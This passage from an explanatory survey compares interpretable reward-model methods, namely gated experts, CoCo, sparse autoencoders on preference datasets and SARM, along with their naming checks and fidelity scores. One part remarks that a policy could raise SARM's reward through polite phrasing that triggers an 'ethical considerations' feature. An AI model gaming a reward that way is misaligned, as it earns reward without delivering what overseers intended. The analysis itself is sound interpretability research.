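- "requests the generation of computer code or technical scripts"
- "asks for legal or procedural advice regarding a specific real-world situation"
- "requests assistance with illegal, harmful, or unethical activities"

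The experts' names describe kinds of request, much like "cooking" and "fiction" in the Reddit experiment. They don't describe qualities of an answer, such as honesty or brevity, because the gate takes only the prompt as input and the names come only from prompts. This limits what users can do with the experts, because someone who asks about a contract has already chosen the domain, and asking for "more legal advice" doesn't specify how to answer.

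The 20 experts are also not all distinct. Three have names that refer to harmful requests, and the gate's weights for two of these have a correlation of 0.96. The penalty on correlated experts can raise the specialisation figure, a seemingly strong 15.1 points, by making experts worse outside their own domain as well as better inside it.

The names don't always show what the experts do. After the gate adapted to "innovativeness", the largest increase in weight went to an expert for questions with "a factual error, logical fallacy, or absurd premise". Wang and colleagues consider this association plausible, but the name describes only the prompts the expert handled, not whether it prefers inventive answers.

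The same group tackled this problem in a second paper. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routing Weights*, argue that the gate's weights show which prompts an expert receives and leave out how it judges the answers. Their method, Contribution-Contrast (CoCo), ranks pairs of answers by

cₖ = gₖ · |Δₖ|,

which is how far the expert moves the final reward in favour of one answer. Here is an invented example for one expert:

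| Pair of answers | Gate's weight | Score difference | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two similar replies to a legal question | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Legal question, one reply cites the statute | 0.60 | 2.0 | 1.20 |
| Request for a joke, one reply is funny | 0.02 | 5.0 | 0.10 |

CoCo selects the second pair, where the expert has influence and scores one answer clearly higher than the other. Ranking by the gate's weight alone would put the first pair on top, and ranking by score difference alone would put the third. A language model then reads the ten pairs with the largest contributions and describes what sets the favoured answers apart. CoCo also applies the sparsity, balance and diversity terms to these contributions during training.

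The names often combine a domain with a preference. On Reddit data, one expert favours "Blunt, sardonic humor rather than polite, measured replies", and another covers legal questions answered with statute citations. These names are closer to what a user could ask for. They can also reveal faults, such as an expert on preference-700K that favours generic, textbook-style exposition over direct answers.

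CoCo's experts matched the full model's choice on 92.9% of their top Reddit pairs, compared with 61.6% for the earlier sparse mixture. This measure favours CoCo because an expert with a large effect on the reward will usually match the model's overall choice. Removing the expert is a stricter test, and it changed the model's choice on 7.2% of the top pairs on Reddit and only 1.3% on preference-700K, so the remaining experts usually produced the same choice. Three of the 20 experts on preference-700K have the same name, "Exact adherence to output-format constraints".

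### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder breaks a feature vector down into a small number of active ingredients. An encoder turns the vector x into a longer or shorter list of activations a, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from them:

a = TopK(W_enc(x − b)), x̂ = W_dec a + b.

TopK keeps the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖², so the autoencoder has to learn a set of directions from which it can rebuild each vector using only a few. Unlike principal components, these directions need not be perpendicular, so humour and friendliness could each have their own even if funny answers are usually friendly. Training doesn't guarantee this, because it optimises reconstruction without reference to human concepts.

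In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) use the method to describe preference datasets. They compute a text embedding (a list of numbers representing the text's content) for each answer and train an autoencoder on the difference between the embeddings of the two answers in each pair. The autoencoder has 32 features, about four of which are active for any one pair. Larger autoencoders produced more redundant features and predicted people's choices hardly any better.

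For each feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs with high activations and names the difference. A smaller model then reads up to 300 new pairs and decides which answer in each has more of the named quality. The researchers keep the name only if these decisions correlate significantly with the feature's activations. Finally, they fit

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + βa + γℓ),

where a is the feature's activation, ℓ is the difference in length, and α, β and γ are fitted numbers. The coefficient β shows whether people favour the feature once length is accounted for. The table gives some examples, with the average change in an answer's chance of winning when it has the feature.

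| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19% | 45% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31% | 16% |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14% | 9% |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | Answers directly instead of asking questions | +7% | 24% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34% | 13% |
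| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7% | 10% |

Movva and colleagues separate what a dataset can measure from what its raters prefer. A dataset can reveal a preference for slang only if some pairs of answers differ in their use of slang. Participants in two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, received the same instructions for starting conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differ mainly in tone and in whether they engage with the question. Community Alignment's answers differ more in content, because one model wrote four answers to each prompt that were meant to reflect diverse values. Developers could check how answers differ before paying anyone to compare them.

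The named features also show that datasets conflict. Anthropic's raters favoured answers that refused unethical requests, while refusal was the most strongly disliked feature on LMArena. After the researchers relabelled the harmful examples in the LMArena data, the safety score on RewardBench 2 rose by 37%, with no loss in overall performance. This is good evidence that the refusal feature reflected a real pattern in the data.

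Logistic regression on the features captured 84% of the predictive signal in the full embeddings and about two thirds of the signal in a fine-tuned reward model. Three outside machine-learning researchers rated all 47 features that predict preferences as interpretable, and 41 as helpful.

Some raters in Community Alignment explained in writing why they preferred an answer, and the autoencoder never saw these explanations. A language model judged that 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. Many feature names are therefore broad enough to match by accident, but the 27-point difference is still substantial. This is one of the few checks here that uses people's own reasons.

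The method is poorly suited to measuring factual accuracy because text embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is right. Movva and colleagues therefore removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as those about mathematics and code. The features are also only associated with raters' preferences and may not explain them. For example, if sustainable options in Community Alignment tend to come with vaguer advice, raters may have been objecting to the vagueness rather than to the sustainability.

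### Rewards built from sparse features

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) builds a sparse autoencoder into the reward model itself. The model, SARM, keeps only the first half of a Llama-3 model's layers and passes their output at the end of the answer through the autoencoder's encoder. The reward is a weighted sum of the encoder's feature activations, Σ wᵢaᵢ, with weights learned from ordinary preference comparisons. The version built on Llama-3 8B has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 can be active at once.

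The team first trained the autoencoder on general web text, then froze the encoder and trained the layers below it for reward modelling. GPT-4o named the features afterwards from texts that activate them. The published examples include some of these texts:

| Name of the feature | Weight | One text that activates it |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +0.00080 | The end of a chemistry calculation |
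| Ethical considerations | +0.00071 | An offer to answer further questions |
| Derogatory and offensive | −0.00083 | A bar joke about an American, a Briton and a German |
| Harmful actions and advice | −0.00088 | Advice to delete evidence of hacking |

The signs of the weights make sense, and anyone can trace a reward back to the features behind it. But the second feature also responds to a polite closing line, which has little to do with ethics, so an answer could gain that part of the reward by being polite. Even when a name fits most of a feature's examples, readers who rely on it could miss the easiest way to exploit the feature.

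Zhang and colleagues tested whether they could control the reward model by picking the feature most associated with safe answers and multiplying its weight. Rewards for the preferred answers to safety prompts in RewardBench 2 rose clearly, while rewards for all other answers hardly changed. This shows that the feature is selective, but not what a policy would learn from the larger weight. The policy might simply use more of whatever phrases activate the feature.

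The structure did not hurt accuracy on that benchmark. SARM scored 73.6, compared with 71.8 for an 8B Skywork model and 66.5 for ArmoRM. Replacing the trained encoder with a random one of the same size lowered the score to 68.4, so the learned features do help. On preference-700K, however, the audit by Wang and colleagues found that SARM was less accurate than a single head (75.7% versus 83.5%), though the two had different backbones.

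### How the names compare

A name can only be as informative as the examples behind it.

| Method | What the name is based on | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| DRM | The benchmark category on which the head does best | Accuracy on about 80 pairs |
| Sparse mixture | The 20 prompts with the highest gate weights | Match with new prompts, accuracy, changed weights |
| CoCo | The 10 pairs with the largest contributions | Match with new pairs, removal of the expert |
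| *What's In My Human Feedback?* | Five pairs with high activations | Match with new pairs, raters' own explanations |
| SARM | Texts that activate the feature | Sign of the weight, one changed weight |

The CoCo paper compares four of these methods on fidelity, the rank correlation between a dimension's activity on new examples and a language model's judgement of whether those examples fit the dimension's name. A fidelity of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

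| Method | Preference-700K | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| SARM | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| *What's In My Human Feedback?* | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Sparse mixture | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| CoCo | 0.36 | 0.42 |

The group that ran this comparison developed the two methods that did best. Preference-700K also contains a lot of mathematics and code, which Movva and colleagues deliberately leave out of their own analyses. Methods that name dimensions by domain have an advantage too, because it is easier to decide whether a prompt is about cooking than whether one answer is more optimistic than another. Even so, the best value is 0.42, which corresponds to less than a fifth of the variation in rank, so the names don't describe most of what these dimensions respond to.

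Human ratings were more favourable. Five annotators rated CoCo's names highest for quality, but they saw only the top ten examples for each expert, and a name written to fit extreme cases can fail on ordinary ones. The checks above also used only unedited answers. The edit test from the previous section could be applied here too, by adding a polite closing line to an answer and seeing whether SARM's "ethical considerations" feature becomes active.

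Features that describe answers could also be used in DPA. The encoder of Movva and colleagues is linear before the TopK step, so multiplying an answer's embedding by one feature's encoder weights would give that answer a score. A developer could add the score for headings and lists to the reward vector and let users give it a negative weight. This would require no ratings, but the developer would first need to check that the score rises when headings are added to an answer and stays the same when the answer is only made longer.
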